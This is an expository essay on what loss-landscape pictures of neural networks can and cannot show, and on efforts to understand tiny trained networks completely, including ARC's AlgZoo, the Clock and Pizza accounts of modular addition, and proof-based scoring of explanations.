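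Inside the bowl, a few runs are enough to predict much about the rest. Lourie and colleagues used random samples of 48 runs to bound the improvement from further searching. A method that assumed nothing about the surface's shape gave no useful bounds beyond the first eight runs. Huang and Li found that training on only a tenth of the data ranked settings much as training on all of it did, with a typical correlation above 0.85. Rankings also carried over from one dataset to another, but less reliably. The best tenth of settings on one dataset typically overlapped with the best tenth on another by about 40%.

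These forecasts cover the score, usually averaged over random seeds, but not the final weights of a particular run. Near the critical learning rate, even the exact formula for the two-weight network doesn't predict those weights. We can use it to show that a run from (3, 1) at a learning rate of 0.435 will reach zero loss, but we can find its final sharpness, 2.8, only by carrying out the training steps.

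## When do pictures of networks and landscapes mislead?

Sohl-Dickstein's fractal images show the whole region they map, because they vary only two learning rates, one on each axis. A plot of the same network's loss landscape would need 272 axes for the weights alone, and a plot for an ordinary image classifier would need about a million. A drawing on paper leaves out nearly all of such a landscape, and how it looks depends heavily on what the person drawing it chooses to keep.

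### Pictures that leave nothing out

We can draw the whole landscape of the two-weight network on a page, including its saddle and both branches of its valley. If a network's input is only two numbers, we can also draw everything it computes by colouring each point of the plane according to the output there. TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors build and train small networks without writing code, redraws such a picture continually during training. It also draws a map for each hidden unit. *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) notes this feature and borrows the design for quantum models. With three hidden units, a visitor can watch three edges form a rough triangle around a cluster of points.

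Chris Olah explored networks of this kind in the essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) because they are much easier to study than deep networks in general. Pictures like these can lead to theorems. For example, suppose one class of points fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it. A layer of two tanh units can stretch and bend the plane but cannot tear it, so the disc stays inside the ring however many such layers follow, and no straight line can separate the two classes. A layer of three units can lift the disc out of the plane, so that a flat surface can separate the disc from the ring.

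This explains a small case completely, but it has not led to much else. In a 2025 discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah wrote that after a decade of trying he had got little out of topology and had done better by looking for features that correspond to directions in a network. One likely reason is that a layer with hundreds of units usually has enough dimensions to move one class clear of another, so the obstacle in the picture disappears.

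The Playground shows the whole function a network computes, but not the network's landscape. Even a network with two inputs and three hidden units has 13 weights, counting the constant terms, so nobody can draw its landscape. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), the paper about the Playground, says the tool is meant to help users build a mental model of the mathematics, and leaves open whether such a tool could help researchers as well as students.

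### A straight line from start to finish

The simplest way to plot a large landscape is to follow a single line through it. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, took the starting weights θ₀ and final weights θ₁ of a training run and computed the loss at

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for values of α from 0 to 1. Training itself takes a curved path, so the network never visits most of these points. In the seven kinds of model they tried, the loss fell smoothly along the line with only minor exceptions, such as a low barrier near the start for a convolutional network. They concluded that gradient descent succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

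They also found that the two-weight network reproduced all the qualitative features of their curves. But the same network shows how little we can conclude from the curves. As we saw, a run with small steps from (0.5, −0.5) gets stuck at the saddle, even though the loss falls steadily from 0.78 to zero along the straight line from that start to the solution at (1, 1). A straight line can also pass through high loss that a curved path would easily avoid. The solutions (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same valley floor, but halfway along the straight line between them the loss is about 6.2.

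The smooth slopes were partly due to easy tasks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment and got the same result on handwritten digits, but in larger image networks the loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, measurements at a hundred evenly spaced points detected no fall before the very end. Frankle also drew lines to the solution from later points in training. For two networks trained on CIFAR10, the lines crossed barriers when they started from about step 16 of 62,560, and the barriers disappeared only for lines that started thousands of steps into training.

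Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, identified several training methods that reliably prevent the loss from falling steadily along the straight line from the starting point to the solution. They also found that, when the loss does fall steadily, it does so along lines to the same solution from random starting points that training didn't use. We can therefore learn little from a steady fall about the route that training took.

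Some researchers had nevertheless used the shape of the line as a sign of how well training would go. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested this by training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR10 and changing one thing at a time. The table gives four of their results.

| Change to training | Loss along the line | Accuracy on new images |
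|---|---|---|
| Start from weights already trained on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Better |
| Use less training data | Falls steadily | Worse |
| Fix the learning rate at 0.01, not 0.1 or 0.001 | Stays flat, then drops | Better |
| Increase the penalty on large weights | Stays flat, then drops | Worse |

Each shape occurs with both better and worse accuracy, so the shape does not predict accuracy. This only partly answers Goodfellow and his co-authors, who made a claim about how easy it is to reduce the loss. A network given less data may well be easier to train and still do worse on new images. But Vlaar and Frankle also started some runs from the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at the usual random weights. These runs trained faster and reached higher accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that barriers on the line make training difficult.

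### Random slices and filter normalisation

The best-known landscape pictures are surfaces over a plane. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, took the final weights θ* of a network, chose two random directions δ and η in the space of weights, and plotted

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

The final weights are at the centre of the plot, and each other point shows the loss after changing all the weights at once.

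Plots of the loss can mislead when the networks being compared have weights of different sizes. Adding 1 to a weight of 100 changes little, while adding 1 to a weight of 0.01 may ruin the network. Li and colleagues trained an image network with batches of 128 and 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. When they repeated the training with a penalty on large weights, the small-batch valley became the narrower one, although the small-batch solution still did better on new images. The penalty had shrunk the small-batch weights more, because smaller batches mean more training steps per pass through the data. The size of the weights changed how wide the valleys looked but not what the network computed, because the network automatically rescaled its internal values.

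Their remedy is filter normalisation. A filter here is the set of weights that feeds one unit. They draw a random direction d and then, for each filter w, rescale the matching part of d to the same length:

d ← d × ‖w‖ / ‖d‖

In the two-weight network, each filter has a single weight, so a normalised step changes both weights by the same percentage. The solutions (1, 1) and (4, ¼) differ greatly in sharpness, but raising both weights by 10% changes the output from 1 to 1.21 in either case. After normalisation, the two plots are identical, as they should be, because both solutions compute the same function.

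The correction works when a whole layer is rescaled, but not when a single ReLU unit is rescaled, a case Dinh and colleagues described. Rescaling one unit can leave each filter in the next layer with one weight much smaller than the rest. A normalised random direction still changes that weight about as much as the others, so the rescaling alters the plot even though the network still computes the same function.

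Li and colleagues used these plots to study skip connections, which add the input of one or more layers to their output. ResNets are built around these connections. Without them, the plot for a 20-layer network was a fairly regular bowl, but at 56 layers it was full of ridges and steep walls, and at 110 it was worse. With skip connections, the central part of the bowl had almost the same shape at 20 and 110 layers. They concluded that skip connections keep the landscape from becoming chaotic, which helps explain why very deep networks need them. They also failed to train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even at very low learning rates.

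The rough plots are good evidence of a rough landscape, because if a slice of a surface has ridges and hollows, so does the surface. It is less clear that the roughness makes training fail. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary random weights give a loss below 2.5, while the smooth bowls rise to 4 or more, so training probably starts inside the bowl. But a starting point can have the same loss as a point in the bowl without being near it. The starting point almost certainly lies off the slice, so the plot doesn't show its surroundings.

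A proof can cover the whole landscape, though so far not for ResNets. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that networks with many connections from hidden units straight to the output have no bad local valleys. It also includes a picture of a random slice in which adding these connections smooths the surface. This picture illustrates the theorem, but the theorem does not cover ResNets, because their skip connections go around a few layers at a time.

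### A saddle that looks like a minimum

A smooth slice is much weaker evidence than a rough one. Consider a level point in a landscape with 1,000 weights, where the curvature is +1 in 900 perpendicular directions and −1 in the other 100. This is a saddle, with a hundred independent ways down. Now choose a random direction, as a landscape plot does. If a share p of its squared length lies in the downward-curving directions, the curvature along it is

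(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

On average, p is 0.1 and the curvature is 0.8. Because the direction mixes so many components, p hardly varies between random choices, and the standard deviation of the curvature is about 0.03. The slice would curve downwards only if p exceeded 0.5, which would put the curvature about thirty standard deviations below its mean, so in practice every random slice looks like a minimum.

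Drawing more slices does not help, because they would all give the same wrong picture of the saddle. A smaller model would not reveal the problem either. At the saddle of the two-weight network, the loss curves upwards along half of all straight lines through the origin and downwards along the other half, so a few random lines would soon reveal the saddle.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, showed that the average curvature of a random slice is proportional to the average of all the curvatures in the full landscape. A saddle will therefore usually look like a minimum if upward curvature dominates, and like a maximum if downward curvature does. Even a fairly small imbalance can have this effect. In one of their examples, 1,000 curvatures are +1 and 800 are −1, and only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle.

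They then computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian for two trained networks. For a ResNet-56 with 855,770 weights, the values were 5,007.9 and −16.4. For DenseNet-121, an image network with about seven million weights, the values were 1,937.5 and −109.1. In both cases, a random slice through the same point, with filter normalisation, showed a minimum.

To fix this, Böttcher and Wheeler plot the loss along the eigenvectors with the most positive and the most negative curvature, which they call Hessian directions. Writing out the Hessian of the ResNet would take more than 700 billion numbers, but standard methods can find these eigenvectors from products of the Hessian with a vector, which a computer can calculate without the full matrix. In the new plots, both networks sat on saddles. Böttcher and Wheeler followed the downward direction from DenseNet-121's final weights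 and found weights with a training loss more than ten times lower. The loss on new images was large there, so moving to those weights would not have made the network more useful.

Li and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They warned that a convex-looking plot means only that upward curvature dominates, and they mapped the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest across their plots. In the smooth regions, the negative eigenvalues were tiny, often less than 1% of the size of the positive ones, so Li and colleagues concluded that the plots had missed nothing major. The DenseNet-121 result suggests some caution about that conclusion, because a much lower training loss lay in the direction of the most negative curvature, even though that curvature was only about 6% as large as the most positive.

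A Hessian plot is selective too, since it shows only the two most extreme directions out of hundreds of thousands. It can show that a point is a saddle, but not how many directions lead downhill. Random slices are better for estimating average curvature, which is what Böttcher and Wheeler use them for. They advise against using the flatness of a random slice to judge how well a network generalises. Li's group had reported that flatter plots went with lower test error, but broader tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues found no reliable link between sharpness and generalisation.

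### Orderly paths from random steps

Researchers also want to draw the path that training takes across the landscape. Random directions are useless for this because, in a space of a million weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.0008, so a random axis misses almost all of the movement. Li and colleagues instead used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The first two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that training moves in a very low-dimensional space, and attributed it to large, nearly convex regions in the landscape.

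Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what the same analysis gives for a path with no landscape at all. They studied a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. If the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th principal component accounts for a share of the variation equal to

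6 / (π²k²)

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component captures 61% of the variance and the second captures 15%. Together they capture about three quarters, which is well within the range that Li and colleagues found for training paths.

The plotted path is also orderly. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). If x is cos(πt/n), then cos(2πt/n) is 2x² − 1, so a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, the loops and other figures produced by plotting one regular oscillation against another. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely.

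The order comes from the fact that random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape apart from a rotation, so principal component analysis produces the same curves each time.

When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The network eventually classified 71% of the validation images correctly, so it had learned a great deal, but the smooth curves were not evidence of that. Researchers could detect one difference from a random walk only by comparing the results with the formula. The first component accounted for more of the variation than the formula predicts, especially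 late in training, which suggests that the weights kept drifting in a consistent direction.

### Landscape plots of language models

Language models have many more weights than these image networks, so a slice leaves out even more. Recent plots of language models differ mainly in how the direction was chosen and what else was measured.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes of increasing size to models with seven or eight billion weights. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed the same until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. The plots look like a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. The basin was less distinct in smaller models.

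The vertical axis of these plots shows the share of test questions that the model gets wrong, not the loss that training reduces. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If a change to the weights lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.6, the model still picks it, so its score stays the same although the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues report that the surface is smooth, without a distinct basin, when they measure likelihood instead. They argue that the basin is not only a by-product of the threshold at which the model's choice changes, because models inside the basin often word their answers differently and still reach the right result. That is interesting evidence about the models' abilities, but the flat floor is not a feature of the loss landscape in the usual sense.

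They also tested whether one random direction is representative of the others. For one model's safety score, they established with 99% confidence that changes of a given size leave the score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. Such a result needs as few as 44 random directions, because if only 90% of directions were safe, the chance that all 44 would be safe is below 1%. But the test covers only random directions, and the saddle example shows that these can give almost identical results while missing a hundred directions that lead downhill. Chen and colleagues used optimisation to look for a harmful direction, and found one in which even the smallest change they plotted destroyed every ability.

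Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random either, so plots in random directions do not directly show what it does. The researchers therefore also plotted the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. In the direction of the developers' own later version of a model, the basin looked much the same as in random directions, but it was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions. In the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful requests, the safety score collapsed rapidly while the other abilities remained.

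In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined random slices with a measurement in the full space. They trained language models with 93 and 170 million weights and plotted the loss along the same random direction at successive points early in training. The curve widened steadily. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian also fell steeply after the first step, so the widening was not just a feature of the slice. This is the opposite of the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues found in smaller networks.

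From this they predicted that training with a larger maximum learning rate needs a proportionally longer warmup, the initial period in which engineers gradually raise the learning rate. The prediction held over an eightfold range of learning rates but failed at the next higher one. The argument also has a gap. These models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Zhou and colleagues derive a stability limit for such methods from a version of the Hessian rescaled by the optimiser, but beside the slices they plot the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. Even so, a picture is better evidence when it comes with a matching measurement and a prediction that could fail.

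*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) plots the loss landscape along the direction in which training changes the weights. In this direction, the landscape sharpens until the loss begins to fall more slowly, then flattens considerably, most clearly in larger models. The plots are relevant to training because the model moves in this direction, whereas a random slice might not be. However, they show only that the change in sharpness and the slowdown in the loss happen at about the same time, not that one causes the other.

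### What a picture needs before it counts as evidence

Pictures are most reliable when they contradict a general claim. A single barrier on the straight line from the initial to the final weights refutes the claim that the loss always falls steadily along that line, and a single downward-curving slice through a point where the slope is zero shows that the point is not a minimum. Pictures also suggest hypotheses. People saw fractal boundaries in images before anyone proved that a toy model has them, and plots of the loss landscape make it easier to state and test the idea that skip connections smooth it. Pictures can mislead because a ball rolling down a smooth bowl feels like an explanation of training, even to someone who has never asked where the ball stops.

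A picture can support a positive claim only if it is compared with a null model, a simple case that lacks the property in question but is plotted the same way. For a training path, the null model is a random walk. For a line from the starting weights to the solution, it can be a line from random weights that the run never visited. For a bowl in a random slice, it can be a simple function with curvatures of +1 and −1, which involves no network or data and has a saddle at the centre. Böttcher and Wheeler note that their plots of ResNet-56 resemble plots of this function.

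A picture of a loss landscape also needs a quantity measured in the full parameter space, such as the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian. This quantity has to match the claim. The largest eigenvalue helps determine whether gradient descent is stable, and the smallest helps determine whether a point is a saddle.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) draws a conclusion without these checks. It compares surface plots of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, before and after fine-tuning with a method that restricts how the weights can change. Both plots have steep cliffs in similar places, and the paper presents this as "quantitative evidence" that the safety-relevant regions of the landscape survive fine-tuning. But plots of two nearby points in the same landscape, drawn along the same two directions, will often look alike whether or not the model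 is still safe. A better test would be to fine-tune another copy by the same method until it no longer refuses harmful requests, then plot it along the same directions. If the cliffs are still in the same places, they are not evidence that safety has survived.

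## Is any small trained network fully understood?

A network with only ten weights is small enough to examine whole. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, as a test for researchers who hope to understand large ones completely. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on algorithmic tasks that a language model can easily do. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put a lot of work into another with 432 weights but has not managed to understand it fully.

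### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers and have to say which position holds the second-largest. They read one number at a time and keep a small memory, which consists of the values h of the hidden units. When a new number x arrives, the memory changes to

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

where W and u are weights. After the last number, a further set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

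The simplest case has two hidden units and lists of two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. It takes 10 weights. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a perfect version built by hand, which is easy to follow:

h₁ ← ReLU(h₂ − h₁ + x) and h₂ ← ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

The first position scores h₁ − h₂, and the second scores h₂ − h₁. For the list 3, 5, the units hold 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position therefore scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the first position's score is the second number minus the first.

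The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. ARC derived this rate from the weights. The plane of possible lists divides into six regions, and within each one the difference between the two scores is linear in the inputs. The network is always right in four of these regions. In the other two, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so it can be wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The lists it gets wrong make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

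The 32-weight network has four units, takes lists of three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several at once.

The 432-weight network has sixteen units, reads lists of ten numbers and gets 95.3% right. Here ARC could explain only part of the machinery. Two of the units, numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow the rules

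h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄) and h₄ ← ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

If the list begins 2, 5, 3, then h₂ takes the values 0, 2, 5 and h₄ takes the values 2, 3, 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 7 holds this maximum minus the latest number, which is 5 − 3 = 2. Unit 6 holds the same difference but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, which gives 3 − 3 = 0. The two units differ because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 3, so 5 must be the largest number and 3 the second largest. Unit 1 instead leaves out the third-latest number, which here is the 2.

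ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. In the trained network, however, most of the other eleven units have dense connections that nobody has matched to anything in the handmade version, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated units.

### What readers have added

Readers responded to the challenge in the post's comments. One found a formula for four of the units that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those units, but the reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour and had not studied much of the rest of the network.

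Another reader, Martin Keane, replaced all the numbers except the two largest with zeros, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Removing almost any unit badly hurt its performance, so the network seems to need nearly all of them. For these simplified lists, he worked out which units are active at each step, which reduces the remaining steps to multiplication by a matrix. The matrix is different for each of the ninety ways to place the two numbers in ten positions. This is progress on explaining how the network usually succeeds, but all its mistakes depend on the eight smaller numbers that the simplification removes, so an explanation of why it is right 95.3% of the time has to include them.

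Jacob Hilton, who wrote the AlgZoo post, encouraged both readers and asked whether such an argument could be turned into an accuracy estimate. Apart from ARC's own research on related problems, he later recalled no specific work on the models from the previous six months beyond the comments, and he called that progress "fairly marginal".

### ARC's standard of explanation

His question to the readers reflects ARC's unusual idea of explanation, in which explaining a trained network amounts to estimating its loss from its structure. The AlgZoo analyses use accuracy instead, which is closely related. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) called such estimates deductive, or sample-free. He proposed a practical target, that a deductive estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

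Sampling is a hard method to beat for estimating a network's accuracy. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so an ordinary computer can do 10,000 runs almost instantly. If the true accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from those runs has a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A deductive method has to match this using about the same 29 million multiplications, without trying the network on random lists. It also has to do well on average over several similar networks, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

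The 10-weight network passes easily. A handful of operations gave its error rate to within 1 part in 13,000, an accuracy that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to reach by sampling. ARC's estimate for the 32-weight network roughly matches sampling. For the 432-weight network, nobody has an estimate that is competitive with sampling, and ARC would regard one as a major research breakthrough.

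Meeting this standard takes more than a plausible story, because a story can be true of a network and still omit what determines how well it works. The account of the leave-one-out maxima would sound just as convincing if the network were right 80% of the time. To derive the actual accuracy of 95.3%, one also has to specify how large the approximation errors are and how they combine with the behaviour of the other units.

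The ban on sampling stops people from presenting an observation as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical function of n bits whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Based on these samples, the average is probably close to 1. A deductive estimator may count only the inputs it has checked, so its estimate must be 100/2ⁿ until somebody finds the reason for the pattern.

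ARC also has a practical motive, because sampling is not a practical way to estimate the probability of very rare events. Suppose a network does something disastrous only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low for anyone to observe it by sampling. Someone who knows the three conditions, and knows that they are independent, can estimate each probability separately with a few million samples in total and multiply the three estimates.

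### Counting surprises

Matching sampling is only an intermediate target for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). For full understanding, ARC uses a method called surprise accounting. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, this is a coincidence of 256 bits, as if 256 coin tosses had all come up heads.

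Suppose someone points out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, so the total falls to 107. But one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Checking this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

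For a trained network, ARC compares the number of bits an explanation needs with the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The analysis of the 10-weight network uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches, and so claims a full understanding. The same region-by-region check would not count as full understanding of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights themselves.

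By this standard, at least one trained network is fully understood, though it is very small. But the accounting is not fully objective. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities, and it would take 2 bits if there were four kinds of gate to choose from. Also, no one has independently measured how many bits of selection were involved in training the 10-weight network.

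### What one can say against the standard

An explanation can meet ARC's standard without any person understanding it. ARC expects that explanations of real networks will be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and that they may be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. By de Regt's standard of intelligibility, such explanations would not improve our understanding of the networks. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

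ARC also has no formal definition of its key term, "mechanistic", only a rule of thumb that the method should avoid random sampling. Its first attempt at a formal statement had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right number. The revised version requires a single explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. This requirement also helps address the worry that a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what we want to know.

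My main reservation is that the test leaves no room for partial understanding. Researchers learned something about the 432-weight network when they found the leave-one-out maxima, and the discovery let them build a better network by hand. The test is a defensible standard for "fully understood", but as a standard for understanding in general, it would count most of biology as a failure.

The standard at least makes progress measurable. In 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reported estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on particular inputs. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* then opened a contest to improve on the method because it breaks down as networks get deeper,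 according to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC. These networks are untrained, though, and AIcrowd calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

### Adding numbers on a clock

ARC mentions earlier attempts at full understanding, the best known of which concerns modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers first saw grokking, or delayed generalisation, in networks trained on this task.

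Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out a method for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k. The angle for a + b is the sum of the two angles, and the network gets its sine and cosine from products of the separate ones, as in the school formula

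cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. One frequency alone would barely distinguish it from wrong answers, since an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1. The same answer scores only 0.71 with k = 14, so several frequencies together give the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

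Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The network's representation of the input numbers used only a few frequencies, and most units in its hidden layer responded to only one of them. The formula for the scores accounted for about 95% of their variation. Removing one of the five important frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. They also tracked the frequencies through training and found that the circular method developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement on new data. That improvement came as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

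This was far more evidence than most explanations of networks had, and the paper described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other small networks add differently. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the other method the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates.

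A 12-hour dial shows why an average is enough. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from 2 to 8 through the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, which is on the same line, and both pairs add up to 4 on the dial. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers. Their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet, so 1 + 7 looks the same as 2 + 8. With 113 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network needs other frequencies to tell their sums apart.

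The scores reveal which method a network uses. For one frequency, with θ = 2πk/113, the Pizza's score for c is roughly

|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The Pizza's confidence depends on how far apart a and b are, while the Clock's does not. Both kinds of network put the input numbers on circles and use a few frequencies, so finding these features in a network doesn't show which method it uses. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, and those with attention fixed at a constant tended to use the Pizza. Small changes in hyperparameters could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several copies of the methods in parallel.

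None of this refutes the account of Nanda's own network, but another network that does modular addition well and has circles inside has not necessarily learned the Clock. Even the accounts of single networks had a gap, because researchers had observed that the hidden layer produces the right combinations of sines and cosines but had not derived this from its weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) filled much of this gap for Pizza networks by showing that the ReLU units jointly approximate an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

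### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Researchers next tried more complicated groups, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing b and then a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks solve all such tasks by one general method. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. On their account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). For a suitable ρ, the trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace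 is twice the cosine in the Clock's formula. A group generally has several representations, and the ones a network used varied between training runs.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues described a different algorithm in similar networks. They found units whose output depends only on which coset the input belongs to. One coset, for example, is the set of all rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 3. They highlighted the conflict with Chughtai and colleagues because both groups had reverse-engineered networks for the same problem and supported their conclusions with experiments.

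A small construction shows how both could find what they were looking for. Give the five places different numbers v₁ to v₅ that add up to zero. Suppose b moves the card in place 1 to place b(1), and a would move a card to place 5 from the place we can call a⁻¹(5). Two ReLU units are enough to compute

|v at b(1) − v at a⁻¹(5)|

This quantity is zero exactly when the two places are the same, that is, when doing b and then a moves card 1 to place 5. The network can subtract it from the score of every answer that moves card 1 to place 5. With one such pair of units for each combination of card and destination, 50 units in all, only the right answer has nothing subtracted.

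The units in this network respond only to cosets, as Stander and colleagues would expect. But each of their inputs is also a combination of entries from a four-dimensional matrix representation of the group, so an analysis in the style of Chughtai and colleagues would also succeed, except for its false claim that the network multiplies the matrices for a and b.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) revised both accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They describe the units' weights as coming from a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute, which explains why representations and cosets both appear. They also found that the networks nearly share a symmetry with the task. The scores stay almost the same if one multiplies *a* and every possible answer on the left by the same group element, or *b* and every possible answer on the right.

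### Scoring explanations by their proofs

Two earlier accounts had each seemed well supported, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stronger test for a third. They took it from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses explanations of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the explanation.

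Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2024) describe the two parts of such a proof. The first shows that a computation, run on any network's weights, gives a valid bound on that network's accuracy. The second is the record of running that computation on the specific network, and it makes up most of the proof's length.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that is about 16.8 million lists. A trivial proof takes no computation but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Useful proofs lie between these extremes and use facts about the mechanism to reduce the computation. For example, the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof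 that establishes how strongly the network attends to each number does not have to check every list.

The group wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. A false explanation of a network cannot do well on this test, because a proof that relies on it will fail.

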